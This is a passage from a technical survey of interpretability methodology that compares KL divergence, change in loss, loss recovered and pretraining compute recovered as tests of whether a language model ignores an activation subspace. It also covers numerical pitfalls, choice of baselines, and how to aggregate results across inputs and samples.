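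Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, made the gap between KL and logits precise. Let D² be the squared distance between two models' logits, after subtracting each model's mean logit, and let ε be the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With ε below one third, and with KL and D² averaged over inputs, they prove that

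2 KL ≤ D² ≤ (4 (log ε)² / ε) KL

An ablated run can serve as the second model. For the three names, D² is 6, between the limits of 1.5 and 163. The lower limit is useful in practice because it guarantees a small KL divergence when the logits barely move. The upper limit is too loose to be useful because ε is tiny in a real vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, ε cannot exceed 1/50,257, so the factor multiplying KL is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats then allows D to reach 485, or about 2 logits per token if the change is spread evenly. Real predictions give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the limit even weaker. Nielsen and colleagues show that this dependence on ε is unavoidable, apart from the logarithmic factor.

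Experiments with image classifiers show that models with similar predictions can differ internally. Student models trained to imitate a teacher by minimising the KL divergence could match its predictions, but they lost much of the information that simple classifiers could read from the teacher's last layer. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of that information. A small KL divergence is therefore evidence about predictions on the tested inputs, but only weak evidence about what the activations still contain.

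### Numerical faults and how to avoid them

Code that follows the formula for the KL divergence literally often gives wrong answers, most obviously an infinite result. In exact arithmetic the softmax never gives a token zero probability, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero, and if p′ₜ is zero where pₜ is not, the divergence is infinite. Wu and colleagues ran into this with Pythia-160M, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. They reported differences in logits and probabilities instead, although the KL results they did obtain led to the same conclusions. Computing log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids the problem without giving up the measure, because the code never takes the logarithm of a rounded probability.

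Rounding errors are harder to notice because they usually produce plausible numbers. When p and p′ are close, some of the terms pₜ log(pₜ/p′ₜ) are positive and others negative, and they nearly cancel, so the small remainder may be mostly rounding error. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ablated connections in GPT-2 models one at a time and compared PyTorch's standard 32-bit score with an accurate calculation from the same logits. The score was negative or more than 10% off for 19% of connections on one task in GPT-2 small, 46% on another, and 59% in GPT-2 medium.

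These errors occurred in scores below about one millionth of a nat, and the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were the same as in the accurate calculation. They can therefore be ignored when using 32-bit arithmetic and a tolerance of 0.01 nats, but they do affect rankings of very small effects and sums of many such effects. 16-bit arithmetic is much worse. In GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 connections with the highest 16-bit scores were also in the top 1,000 of the accurate calculation.

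Replacing negative KL values with zero, as is usually advised, leaves the positive errors in place, so it can push an average upwards. Computing the last step in higher precision does not help if the probabilities have already lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues repaired PyTorch's KL function so that it gave the correctly rounded answer for its inputs, then used it to compare a language model with two 8-bit copies of itself. The results were still at least 1% off for more than 96% of tokens, because the 16-bit input probabilities were already inaccurate.

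Their remedy is to start from the logits and to rewrite the sum:

KL(p‖p′) = Σₜ [ pₜ log(pₜ / p′ₜ) − pₜ + p′ₜ ]

The extra terms leave the total unchanged, because both distributions sum to 1, but they make every term nonnegative, so large terms no longer cancel. Their code computes each log-ratio from differences between logits and uses a series for terms close to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, this method recovered 99.9% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium.

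Even when computed exactly, the KL divergence includes differences unrelated to the ablation if the normal and ablated runs use different code. Yang and colleagues ran the same unaltered model in two ways, processing a whole text at once and going token by token while reusing stored results. The true divergence between the two was negligible in 32-bit arithmetic, but 0.00002 nats in the 16-bit format FP16 and 0.0011 nats in BF16, which is also 16-bit but less precise. The normal and ablated runs should therefore use the same precision, batch size and caching. One way to check the setup is to run an "ablation" that puts the original activation back and confirm that the divergence is far below the tolerance.

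Some researchers save memory by including only the most likely tokens. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) compute the divergence over the top 100 logits. They use it to check whether an intervention moves a prediction towards a target, and they compare the result with control interventions, so omitting the other tokens matters little there. In an ignorability test, however, the omission can hide the failure the test is meant to detect. For example, suppose the top 100 tokens hold 95% of the probability, and an ablation raises a token outside them from 0.01% to 50% while shrinking all the others in proportion. If we rescale the top 100 to sum to 1, their distribution has not changed and the divergence is zero. Over the full vocabulary it is 0.69 nats. Treating all the remaining tokens as a single outcome gives 0.54 nats, and this method never overstates the full divergence. But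 when the logits are already in memory, the full sum takes very little compute compared with running the model.

### Predictions that are nearly certain

The KL divergence is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when the model is almost sure of the next token. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an ablation lowers the logit difference between them by 2. If the difference falls from 1 to −1, the divergence is 0.46 nats, but if it falls from 7 to 5, the divergence is only 0.004 nats. An ablation strong enough to reverse the confident answer, taking the difference from 7 to −7, gives a divergence of 7 nats. Ablating a subspace can therefore look harmless on text full of predictable tokens, even when a somewhat larger change would have serious effects.

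Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) encountered this problem in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, which studies whether models use the reasoning they write before an answer. They blocked the answer's access to either the prompt or the written reasoning and measured how much the distribution over answers changed. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers had become nearly certain, the divergence after blocking the prompt depended strongly, but not monotonically, on how certain the answer had been. A gradient-based measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to the prompt and to the reasoning, varied more smoothly.

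In a separate comparison of cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Blocking access to the reasoning produced a smaller KL divergence in Qwen3-8B, although one would expect the model with more faithful reasoning to depend on it more. The gradient measure ranked the models as expected, so Jia and colleagues prefer gradients for their purpose. They keep the KL divergence as a complement that works without access to a model's weights.

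Their gradient measure is a share of total sensitivity to small changes, so it cannot replace a tolerance in nats. For an ignorability test, a better response is to record how uncertain the original prediction was on each input and report the divergence separately for confident and uncertain predictions. Raw logit differences can show whether a confident answer has lost much of its lead. If the claim is only that the model's predictions stay the same on these inputs, a small divergence on a confident prediction needs no adjustment.

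### Whether every change is worth preserving

Researchers disagree about whether a test should count every change in the distribution. Some argue that it should, because the distribution is what the model computes, even when the model is wrong. If a model is confidently wrong and ablating some directions makes it wrong in a different way, those directions affected its output, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete. A measure that considers only the correct token can miss this change.

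The opposing view is that part of the distribution is noise. If an ablation makes the correct token much less likely, it has probably removed something the model learned for a reason. If it only moves a little probability between implausible tokens, there may be nothing to explain, and a strict test would force researchers to keep directions that carry only noise.

Picozzi's comparison of separately trained models gives this view some support. For pairs of models that share a vocabulary, the median distance between their predictions on the same text corresponds to a KL divergence of at least 0.09 to 0.50 nats, depending on the pair. Yet the models largely agreed on which texts call for similar predictions. So one model's probabilities contain many details that not every competent model learns, though some of the differences may reflect how good the models are. Someone studying how models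 in general handle language can reasonably disregard one model's quirks, but someone claiming that a particular model ignores a subspace cannot, because the quirks are part of that model's behaviour.

The KL divergence is a compromise between these views. It gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability, whereas a distance between log-probabilities weights all tokens equally. Among tokens with substantial probability, the KL divergence does not distinguish useful predictions from noise.

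We can make that distinction explicit by dividing the vocabulary into groups. The KL divergence equals the divergence between the groups' total probabilities plus the average divergence within the groups, weighted by each group's original probability. In the example with three names, if we put "Mary" and "John" in one group and "Alice" in the other, the divergence within the groups is zero, and all 0.768 nats come from probability that moved from the first two names to "Alice". Wang and colleagues do something similar when they steer a model towards a verb form such as "runs". They set aside the verb forms they mean to affect, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and measure the divergence among those.

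## Using the change in loss and the share of loss recovered

Comparing a model's predictions with real text can separate useful predictions from noise, which the KL divergence does not do. An ablation has removed something useful if it makes the model worse at predicting what people wrote. The cross-entropy loss at one position is −log pₓ, where x is the token that came next, and researchers average it over a text. The change in loss, ΔL, is the ablated model's average loss minus the original's, so a positive value means worse predictions.

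### How the change in loss relates to the KL divergence

When the next token is t, the ablation changes the loss by log(pₜ / p′ₜ). If q is the true distribution of next tokens in text of this kind, then the expected change at any one position is

ΔL = Σₜ qₜ log(pₜ / p′ₜ)

The KL divergence is the same sum with pₜ in place of qₜ, so the two are guaranteed to agree only if q = p, meaning that the next tokens follow the model's own distribution. No model matches the distribution of real text exactly, but one way to make the condition hold is to sample the test text from the original model, using its unmodified probabilities.

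On human text, the change in loss measures something else. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard identity that a model's expected loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, plus the entropy of the text. The entropy is the same for both runs, so it cancels:

ΔL = KL(q‖p′) − KL(q‖p)

The change in loss, ΔL, measures how much further the ablated model's predictions are from the text than the original model's. It can be zero even when the ablation changes the predictions, because two different sets of predictions can be equally far from the text. It is negative if the ablation brings the predictions closer to the text.

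An ablation can change a model's predictions without changing its average loss. Suppose that at each of two positions the model gives the actual next token and one alternative a probability of 0.5 each. An ablation lowers the actual token's probability to 0.409 at the first position, which raises the loss there by 0.2, and raises it to 0.611 at the second, which lowers the loss there by 0.2. The average loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.017 nats at the first position and 0.025 at the second.

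A longer text removes some of this cancellation. If the alternative comes next half the time, as the model predicts, the loss at positions like the first one rises by 0.2 half the time and falls by 0.167 the other half. The average rise is 0.017, the same as the KL divergence.

But more text doesn't help when the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that the ablation happens to correct. In the earlier example with three names, the model gives "Alice" a probability of 10%. Adding 0.1 to the logit of "Alice" raised the loss by 0.0105 when another name came next and lowered it by 0.0895 when "Alice" did. If "Alice" comes next 10.5% of the time, the average change in loss is zero, and if it comes next 20% of the time, the ablation lowers the average loss by about 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.0005 nats in every case, because it does not depend on which name comes next.

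The general relation uses the logit changes Δ from the previous section:

ΔL − KL(p‖p′) = E_p[Δ] − E_q[Δ]

If the logit changes are unrelated to the model's errors, the right-hand side averages out to zero and the change in loss approaches the KL divergence. The change in loss can then be used to estimate the divergence, but this takes far more text than computing the divergence from the two distributions. For small changes, the change in loss on a single token has a variance of about twice the KL divergence. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean therefore takes about 200/KL tokens, even if we treat the tokens as independent. That is 20,000 tokens for a divergence of 0.01 nats and 2 million for 0.0001. Computing the divergence directly avoids this noise because the result doesn't depend on which token came next.

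In practice, gains on some tokens commonly cancel losses on others. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantised copies, which store their numbers with fewer bits. On Wikipedia text, the copies' log-probabilities for individual tokens looked like the originals' with symmetric noise added, so gains and losses largely cancelled in the perplexity. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores each weight's effect on the output separately from its effect on the loss. It found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

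### Loss recovered and its baseline

A loss increase of 0.1 nats is hard for most readers to interpret, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. The measure became common through work on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The rebuilt activation is never exact, so running the rest of the model on it tests whether the model can ignore what the autoencoder left out.

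The percentage compares the altered model with the original and with a deliberately damaged baseline:

Loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_altered) / (L_baseline − L_original)

A score of 100% means the altered model has the same loss as the original, and 0% means it is as bad as the baseline. The usual baseline sets the whole activation to zero. Suppose this gives a loss of 13, the altered model has a loss of 3 and the original has a loss of 2. The score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the perplexity has gone up by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the baseline instead replaces the activation with its mean, and this gives a loss of 5, the same altered model scores only 2/3, or 67%.

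Zeroing a transformer's residual stream can do so much damage that almost any other intervention looks good by comparison. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) includes the losses used to calculate its percentages of loss recovered. The table shows four of the paper's autoencoders in Gemma-7B, whose original loss was 2.54.

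| Activation replaced | Loss with zeros | Loss with autoencoder | Change from original | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 3.19 | +0.65 | 97.7% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 2.78 | 2.68 | +0.13 | 42.3% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.59 | 2.57 | +0.03 | 32.8% |
| Attention output, layer 27 | 3.08 | 2.43 | −0.11 | 121.0% |

In the first three rows, the autoencoder that raised the loss most has the best score. Zeroing the stream at layer 13 raises the loss by almost 28 nats, while zeroing that layer's MLP output raises it by 0.05, so the same increase in loss gives very different percentages. Zeroing the stream at layer 13 also gives a much higher loss than guessing uniformly among Gemma-7B's roughly 256,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 12.45. An altered model that guessed uniformly would score 64% in the first row.

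The autoencoder in the last row almost never used any of its directions, so it effectively replaced the attention output with a constant, yet the average loss fell by 0.11 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training text. A test that only limits how far the loss may rise would pass this ablation, even though the model's predictions must have changed for the average loss to change.

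The main argument for the zero baseline is that Anthropic's early work on sparse autoencoders used it, so keeping it lets researchers compare new scores with old ones. Zero is also easier to specify than a mean, which depends on the texts one averages over. For many comparisons, either baseline gives the same ranking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that changing the baseline at a fixed site in a fixed model only shifts and stretches the scale, so it doesn't change how two kinds of autoencoder rank at that site. They used zero for their comparison, although they called it "arguably too poor a baseline".

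This defence fails when someone reads the percentage as an absolute grade or uses it to compare sites or models. An ignorability test uses the percentage as an absolute grade, because it compares the score with a tolerance. A tolerance of 2% of the loss gap would allow the loss to rise by 0.56 nats for Gemma's residual stream at layer 13, but by only 0.0009 nats for the same layer's MLP output.

Both baselines are still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mean over a batch, on the grounds that zeros can disrupt how the model encodes token positions and push it into states it never normally reaches, which exaggerates the damage. The mean is harder to beat because it already supplies whatever is common to most inputs. It also has the advantage that an autoencoder using fewer and fewer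 directions tends towards a score of 0%, whereas against zeros it keeps a positive score just for reproducing the mean.

However, the mean is not always a usable baseline. At the attention site in the last row of the table, replacing the activation with its mean could lower the loss, which makes the denominator negative. Any autoencoder that raised the loss would then score above 100%.

Reporting the raw change in loss is simpler. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest it for comparing sites and adopted it in their next paper. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports it for nine models, where inserting a standard autoencoder raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. If the original and baseline losses are also reported, readers can compute any percentage they need.

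Whatever the baseline, a good score can't show that an autoencoder found the right directions. As a random baseline, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. These did only modestly worse than fully trained autoencoders on both loss and KL divergence, and a version whose decoder could move slightly from its starting point matched or sometimes beat the fully trained ones. A good score is evidence that the model can do without the remainder, but a quite different set of directions may leave a remainder that the model can do without just as well.

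### Pretraining compute recovered

Raw changes in loss are hard to compare between models. In the experiment with nine models, the autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B both raised the loss by 0.080 nats, but GPT-2 started from a loss of 3.96 and Gemma from 2.88. Lowering the loss by another 0.08 nats takes more compute when a model is already better, so the same increase can correspond to much more training compute in the better model. The models also split text into different tokens, so even their starting losses are not strictly comparable.

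Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute used for training. A model trained with 61% of the compute would then have a loss of 4.1 instead of 4.0, while it would take a cut to 38% of the compute to raise the loss from 2.0 to 2.1.

Pretraining compute recovered is the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when its loss equaled the altered model's. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to compute a similar ratio for comparing trained models. One measures a baseline model's loss on held-out text at regular intervals during training, then fits a curve of loss against training steps. From the curve, one finds the number of steps at which the baseline reached the other model's loss, and divides it by the baseline's total number of steps. If one extends the fitted curve, a model that beats the baseline's final loss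 can get a ratio above 1.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the measure for a language model with 67 million parameters. The paper splits the model's weight matrices into thousands of simple components and predicts how much each one matters on each input. The table shows the loss when the model runs on various selections of these components, without the small part of the weights that the components fail to capture.

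| Components used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks, which shrink less important components by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with predicted importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.13 nats under random masks therefore cancels the benefit of almost three quarters of the training compute. The share of loss recovered would make the same result look excellent. The model with random masks scores 98.4% against a baseline of guessing uniformly among its 50,277 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.83 nats.

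The measure is very sensitive to small changes in loss when it is near 100%. An increase of about 0.01 nats lowers it from 100% to 82%, because the loss was falling slowly by the end of training. A small error in either loss, or a slightly different set of test texts, can therefore move a high score by many percentage points. For a strict tolerance, the raw change in loss is steadier.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) proposed measuring damage in terms of pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million directions on GPT-4's residual stream. Inserting it at a single layer raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero baseline. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute measure because high scores are easy to get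 with the zero baseline.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares its 8% to 27% with this 10% and calls the result favourable, since it replaced weights throughout the model rather than one layer's activations. The paper acknowledges that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. When a small model is trained for a long time, its loss curve is nearly flat at the end, so a tiny increase in loss is equivalent to losing a large share of its training compute. A model that stopped training while its loss was still falling fast would get a much higher score for the same increase.

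The two figures may also be based on different reference curves. Gao and colleagues define theirs as the compute needed to train a language model with a comparable loss, which could be a smaller model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses earlier points in the same model's training. A model partway through training usually has a higher loss than one whose whole training schedule was designed for that amount of compute, so the same altered loss tends to match a larger share of compute on the original model's own curve. The models also differ in scale, and one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute would still be far more capable than a fully trained model with 67 million parameters.

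Pretraining compute recovered is also harder to obtain than the other loss measures. It requires saved losses from the original training run, or a family of similar models from which to estimate the curve, and developers often release neither. Even with a good curve, the score only matches the altered model to an earlier version of the original with the same average loss, and the two may fail on different texts. For example, an ablation could destroy the model's ability to copy names while leaving its grammar intact, whereas the earlier version might be slightly worse at both.

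### When a loss measure suits the purpose

A loss measure is appropriate when only damage to predictive skill matters. Someone who compresses a model to save memory may not care whether its predictions change, as long as they are as good as before. A fall in loss is then welcome, so the tolerance only has to limit increases. The same applies to the claim that a subspace contains nothing that helps the model predict a certain kind of text.

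Many users of compressed models want more than this. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original. They distinguish measures of capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance, such as the KL divergence. They tested six quantisation methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

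Random damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils, even though a four-option question has only one right answer. This is because a model's wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead over the next option than its right answers do, so they change more easily. In a 4-bit copy of the chat version of Llama-2-13B, 16.9% of the original's wrong answers on one benchmark changed, compared with 8.7% of its right ones. The original had fewer wrong answers than right ones, but many of the wrong answers that changed became right, so the numbers of answers corrected and spoiled were roughly equal.

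Some software depends on two models choosing the same tokens. In speculative decoding, for example, a faster model drafts several tokens and the main model keeps those it agrees with, so every disagreement wastes time even if the draft was just as good. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the top token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate was close to the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) averaged over positions, with a median ratio of 1.05 between them. KL divergence tracked the rate less consistently, since the factor that converts its square root into a rate of changed tokens varied fourfold between models and kinds of text. Total variation is therefore easier to interpret than KL when the choices need to match, and the change in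 loss is not a substitute for either.

The claim that a model ignores a subspace is likewise about the model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour improves its predictions. A clear rise in loss refutes the claim, because the loss cannot rise unless the predictions change, but an unchanged loss does not establish it. The subspace may affect predictions in ways that help on some tokens and hurt on others, or contribute errors that real text would penalise. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' experiment, replacing the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B with a constant lowers the loss. Someone compressing the model for use on the same text could reasonably make that replacement. An explanation of how the original model makes its predictions would still have to include the output, because it is part of the reason that the original model predicts this text worse than the modified one does.

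## Averaging over inputs and positions, or setting a limit for each

The logit difference, the KL divergence and the change in loss each give one number per prediction. A test covers thousands of predictions, so the researcher has to combine these numbers before comparing them with a tolerance. Most papers take the average, which can hide the few inputs on which the model does use the subspace.

### Four rules for combining inputs

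Suppose an ablation produces a KL divergence of 5 nats on 1 input in 1,000 and 0.001 nats on each of the others. The mean is (5 + 999 × 0.001) / 1,000, or about 0.006 nats, which looks negligible. But on the first input, the ablation makes the tokens that were originally likely about 150 times less likely (e⁵ ≈ 148, as a geometric average weighted by the original probabilities).

Four common rules give different verdicts on this ablation.

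| Rule | Value in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is at most 0.01 nats | 0.006 nats | Pass |
| The 99th percentile is at most 0.01 nats | 0.001 nats | Pass |
| At most 0.01% of inputs exceed 0.01 nats | 0.1% | Fail |
| The maximum is at most 0.01 nats | 5 nats | Fail |

The percentile rule and the share rule are two ways of stating the same limit. The 99th percentile is at most 0.01 nats when no more than 1% of inputs exceed 0.01 nats. The two rules gave different results here only because one allowed 1% of inputs to fail and the other 0.01%. Neither accounts for how far an input exceeds the threshold, so a change of 0.011 nats counts as much as one of 5 nats.

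A limit on the mean gives some protection against large failures, but the guarantee is weak. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the share of inputs that reach a value t is at most the mean divided by t (Markov's inequality). With a mean of 0.006 nats, at most 6% of inputs can reach 0.1 nats and at most 0.12% can reach 5 nats. To guarantee with this bound that no more than 1 input in 1,000 reaches 0.1 nats, the mean would have to be at most 0.0001 nats, so it is simpler to count those inputs directly.

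Only the maximum matches a claim that the model never uses a subspace. But it depends on a single input, so one corrupted text or numerical fault can determine the result. It also tends to rise as the sample grows, so tests of the same subspace on 1,000 inputs and on 1,000,000 will usually give different maxima. The average over the worst 1% of inputs is steadier and still reflects the size of the failures. In the example, this average is 0.5 nats.

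### Changes that cancel between prompts

Averaging is riskier with a signed measure. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the mean change is zero despite the large effect on every prompt. Changes in loss can cancel in the same way. KL divergence is never negative, so its mean is zero only if no prediction changed. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging also prevents cancellation in the logit difference.

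*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found this kind of cancellation in a well-known result. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for the task with two names, and reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with average values. That experiment tests whether the rest of the model can be ignored. On individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher on prompts that mentioned the repeated name first.

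The paper concludes that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average, because scores far above 100% offset scores below zero, but not on many individual prompts. It recommends reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Wu and colleagues think that most of this variation is harmless. The main cause was again division by very small clean-to-corrupted gaps. Scores still varied widely when the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation did not arise mainly because a circuit chosen for its average performance suits some prompts better than others.

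This is a good objection to setting a per-prompt limit on a normalised score, since the result would often depend on the prompt with the smallest gap. It doesn't apply to measures in logits or nats, which aren't divided by the gap, so a per-prompt limit should use one of those.

Wu and colleagues also warn against reading much into a good score on one prompt. A circuit and the full model can compute quite different functions that happen to agree on that prompt. Agreement across many varied prompts is much less likely to be a coincidence.

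### An ablation that matters only at line breaks

Even without cancellation, an average can hide an effect confined to one kind of token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than a page, so it has to keep track of how many characters are in the current line.

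To find where the model stores this count, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each count from 1 to 150, they then averaged the activations after an early layer. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages.

Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's components along the leading directions at one early layer, and did the same for random subspaces of equal rank. They measured the loss separately for tokens followed by a line break and for all other tokens. Ablating the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a separate experiment, they replaced the activation's component in the six-dimensional subspace with its average for a different count, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

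The size of such an effect in an average depends on how common line breaks are. Suppose the ablation raises the loss by 3 nats before each line break and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If 1 token in 15 is a line break, the mean rises by 0.2 nats. If only 1 token in 3,000 is a line break, as might happen in a collection of web pages, it rises by 0.001 nats. The model uses the subspace in the same way in both cases, but under a tolerance of 0.01 nats on the mean, the subspace would count as nearly ignored only in the second.

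Gurnee and colleagues knew which tokens to separate because they already had a hypothesis about what the subspace does. Someone without a hypothesis can sort the inputs by KL divergence and read those with the highest values. If most are line breaks, closing brackets or dates, the subspace probably has a specific function that doesn't show in the average.

### One subspace for every input, or a different one for each

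A researcher might claim that the model ignores one particular subspace on every input, or that on every input it ignores some subspace, which may be different each time. The second claim is much easier to satisfy. If an activation has 1,000 dimensions and the model's output on any one input depends on only 20 of them, then 980 dimensions are ignorable on each input. But if each of the 1,000 dimensions matters on at least one input, no dimension is ignorable on every input.

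In GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 712 connections for the sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and", which should continue with a plural verb. Keeping only these connections reduced the model's preference for a plural verb only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.34 in probability. On "The teachers the parent", keeping the same connections changed the preference from 0.12 in favour of one verb form to 0.22 in favour of the other. The connections outside the circuit were therefore ignorable on the first sentence but not on the second.

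The clearest measurement across many inputs is of the weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. An average of 205 of the 9,972 live components, or about 2.1%, matter at any one token position, so each live component matters at about 1 position in 49 on average. One could leave out about 98% of them at a typical position, but the set left out would have to vary between positions, because every live component matters somewhere.

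A component counts as live if its importance, which is between 0 and 1 at each position, has a mean above one in a million. A component with an importance of 1 at one position in 500,000 and 0 elsewhere is live by this definition, but a threshold of 0.001 would have excluded it. The 28,940 components that are not live are mostly spare capacity in the decomposition method, so they don't show that the original model has parts it never uses.

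These figures describe components of the weights. Even the per-position claim is approximate, because the loss rose when the model ran on only the components that mattered.

In the forum post *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) made an early attempt to study the same question in the activations of Llama 3 8B. For each text, the author collected the activations from all layers and token positions and found the directions along which they were largest. The author then restricted each layer to writing along the top n directions and looked for the smallest n at which the text was as probable as in the unaltered model. A short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

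For four texts, the overlaps between these subspaces were within about 1% of the overlaps expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. In a set of 1,291 texts, even the least-used direction seemed to be in use in about half. The author concluded that Llama 3 8B has no dimensions reserved for particular topics.

The post describes this as a null result from a few days' work and lists several weaknesses. It chose directions by size rather than by their effect on the output, and it combined layers that may use the same direction for different purposes. It also used the probability of the text, which has the same weakness as the change in loss, instead of the KL divergence. In a sample this large, random subspaces would include every direction about equally often. But some directions were included for only about half of the texts and others for nearly all of them, which suggests that the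 texts share some directions more than chance would produce.

A small count of important directions is easy to misread in the same way. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes at the start of Llama 3.1 8B affect the residual stream at the end. The effective rank of the overall Jacobian, a measure of how many directions carry most of the effect, was 6.7 out of 4,096. But the leading directions can differ between inputs. If 586 inputs each had seven different directions, those directions could together span the whole space.

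Some evidence also suggests that inputs share sensitive directions. Picozzi averaged the pullback Fisher operator over a set of reference prompts and used it to design changes to a model's behaviour. These changes also worked on new prompts, and disturbed the model's behaviour on reference texts less than changes designed without the operator. Averaging the operator is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates for a subspace that the model ignores on all inputs.

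The best test of a fixed subspace comes from compression, where engineers must choose which directions to delete before knowing the model's future inputs. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) removed one fixed set of directions at each layer, choosing those along which activations are small and to which the output is insensitive. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, deleting 10% of the dimensions still caused a mean KL divergence of 0.17 to 0.44 nats. An older method that chooses directions only by the size of the activations caused 0.19 to 0.75 nats.

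So deleting even a carefully chosen tenth of the dimensions exceeded a tolerance of 0.01 nats by a wide margin. However, the method may not have found the best dimensions to delete, and the figures combine the effects of deletions in many layers. The damage also varied with the kind of input. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting 10% of the dimensions lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.3% to 81.4%, and lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 74.5% to 65.8%.

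To choose directions, Thrash and colleagues average the squared size of the activation along each direction over all tokens, separately average the output's sensitivity to that direction, and multiply the two averages. This saves a lot of memory but doesn't account for whether the two quantities are large on the same tokens. Suppose that, on 1% of tokens, the activation has a component of length 1 along a direction v and the sensitivity vᵀKv is also 1, and that both are zero on all other tokens. Removing the direction changes the prediction by about ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5 nats on the affected tokens, so the true mean is 0.005 nats. The product of the two averages gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 nats, a hundred times too small. A direction with a specific function, such as representing the character count, may well behave like this, which is a good reason to test the chosen subspace by actually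 ablating it.

### What a sample can show

No sample can prove that the model ignores a subspace on every possible input, but a sample can limit how often the model fails to ignore it. Call an input a violation if its KL divergence exceeds the tolerance. If a fraction v of all inputs are violations, the chance of finding none among n independent inputs is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on v is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

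v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 inputs and no violations, the limit is just under 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 inputs with no violations. A single violation among 3,000 inputs raises the limit to about 0.16%, which is still useful, so there is no need to discard the subspace or drop the input without reporting it.

Small samples also make the mean unreliable when large changes are rare. In the earlier example, where 1 input in 1,000 moves by 5 nats, about 37% of samples of 1,000 inputs would contain no such input, and their measured mean would be 0.001 nats instead of 0.006. About 26% of samples would contain two or more, which would raise the mean above 0.01 nats. Whether the subspace met a tolerance of 0.01 nats on the mean would therefore depend on which inputs were sampled. A researcher whose sample contained none of the rare inputs could not detect this problem from the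 usual standard error.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document are not, because they share a topic, a format and often whole phrases. If a researcher takes 3,000 positions from six documents, and the subspace matters only in code, the result depends mainly on whether any of the six contains code. It is safer to take one position from each of 3,000 documents, or to treat each document as one input and record its largest divergence.

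The researcher also has to choose the subspace on one set of inputs and test only that subspace on a fresh set. If someone instead tests 100 subspaces that each have a violation rate of 0.1%, about five will show no violations on 3,000 inputs by chance.

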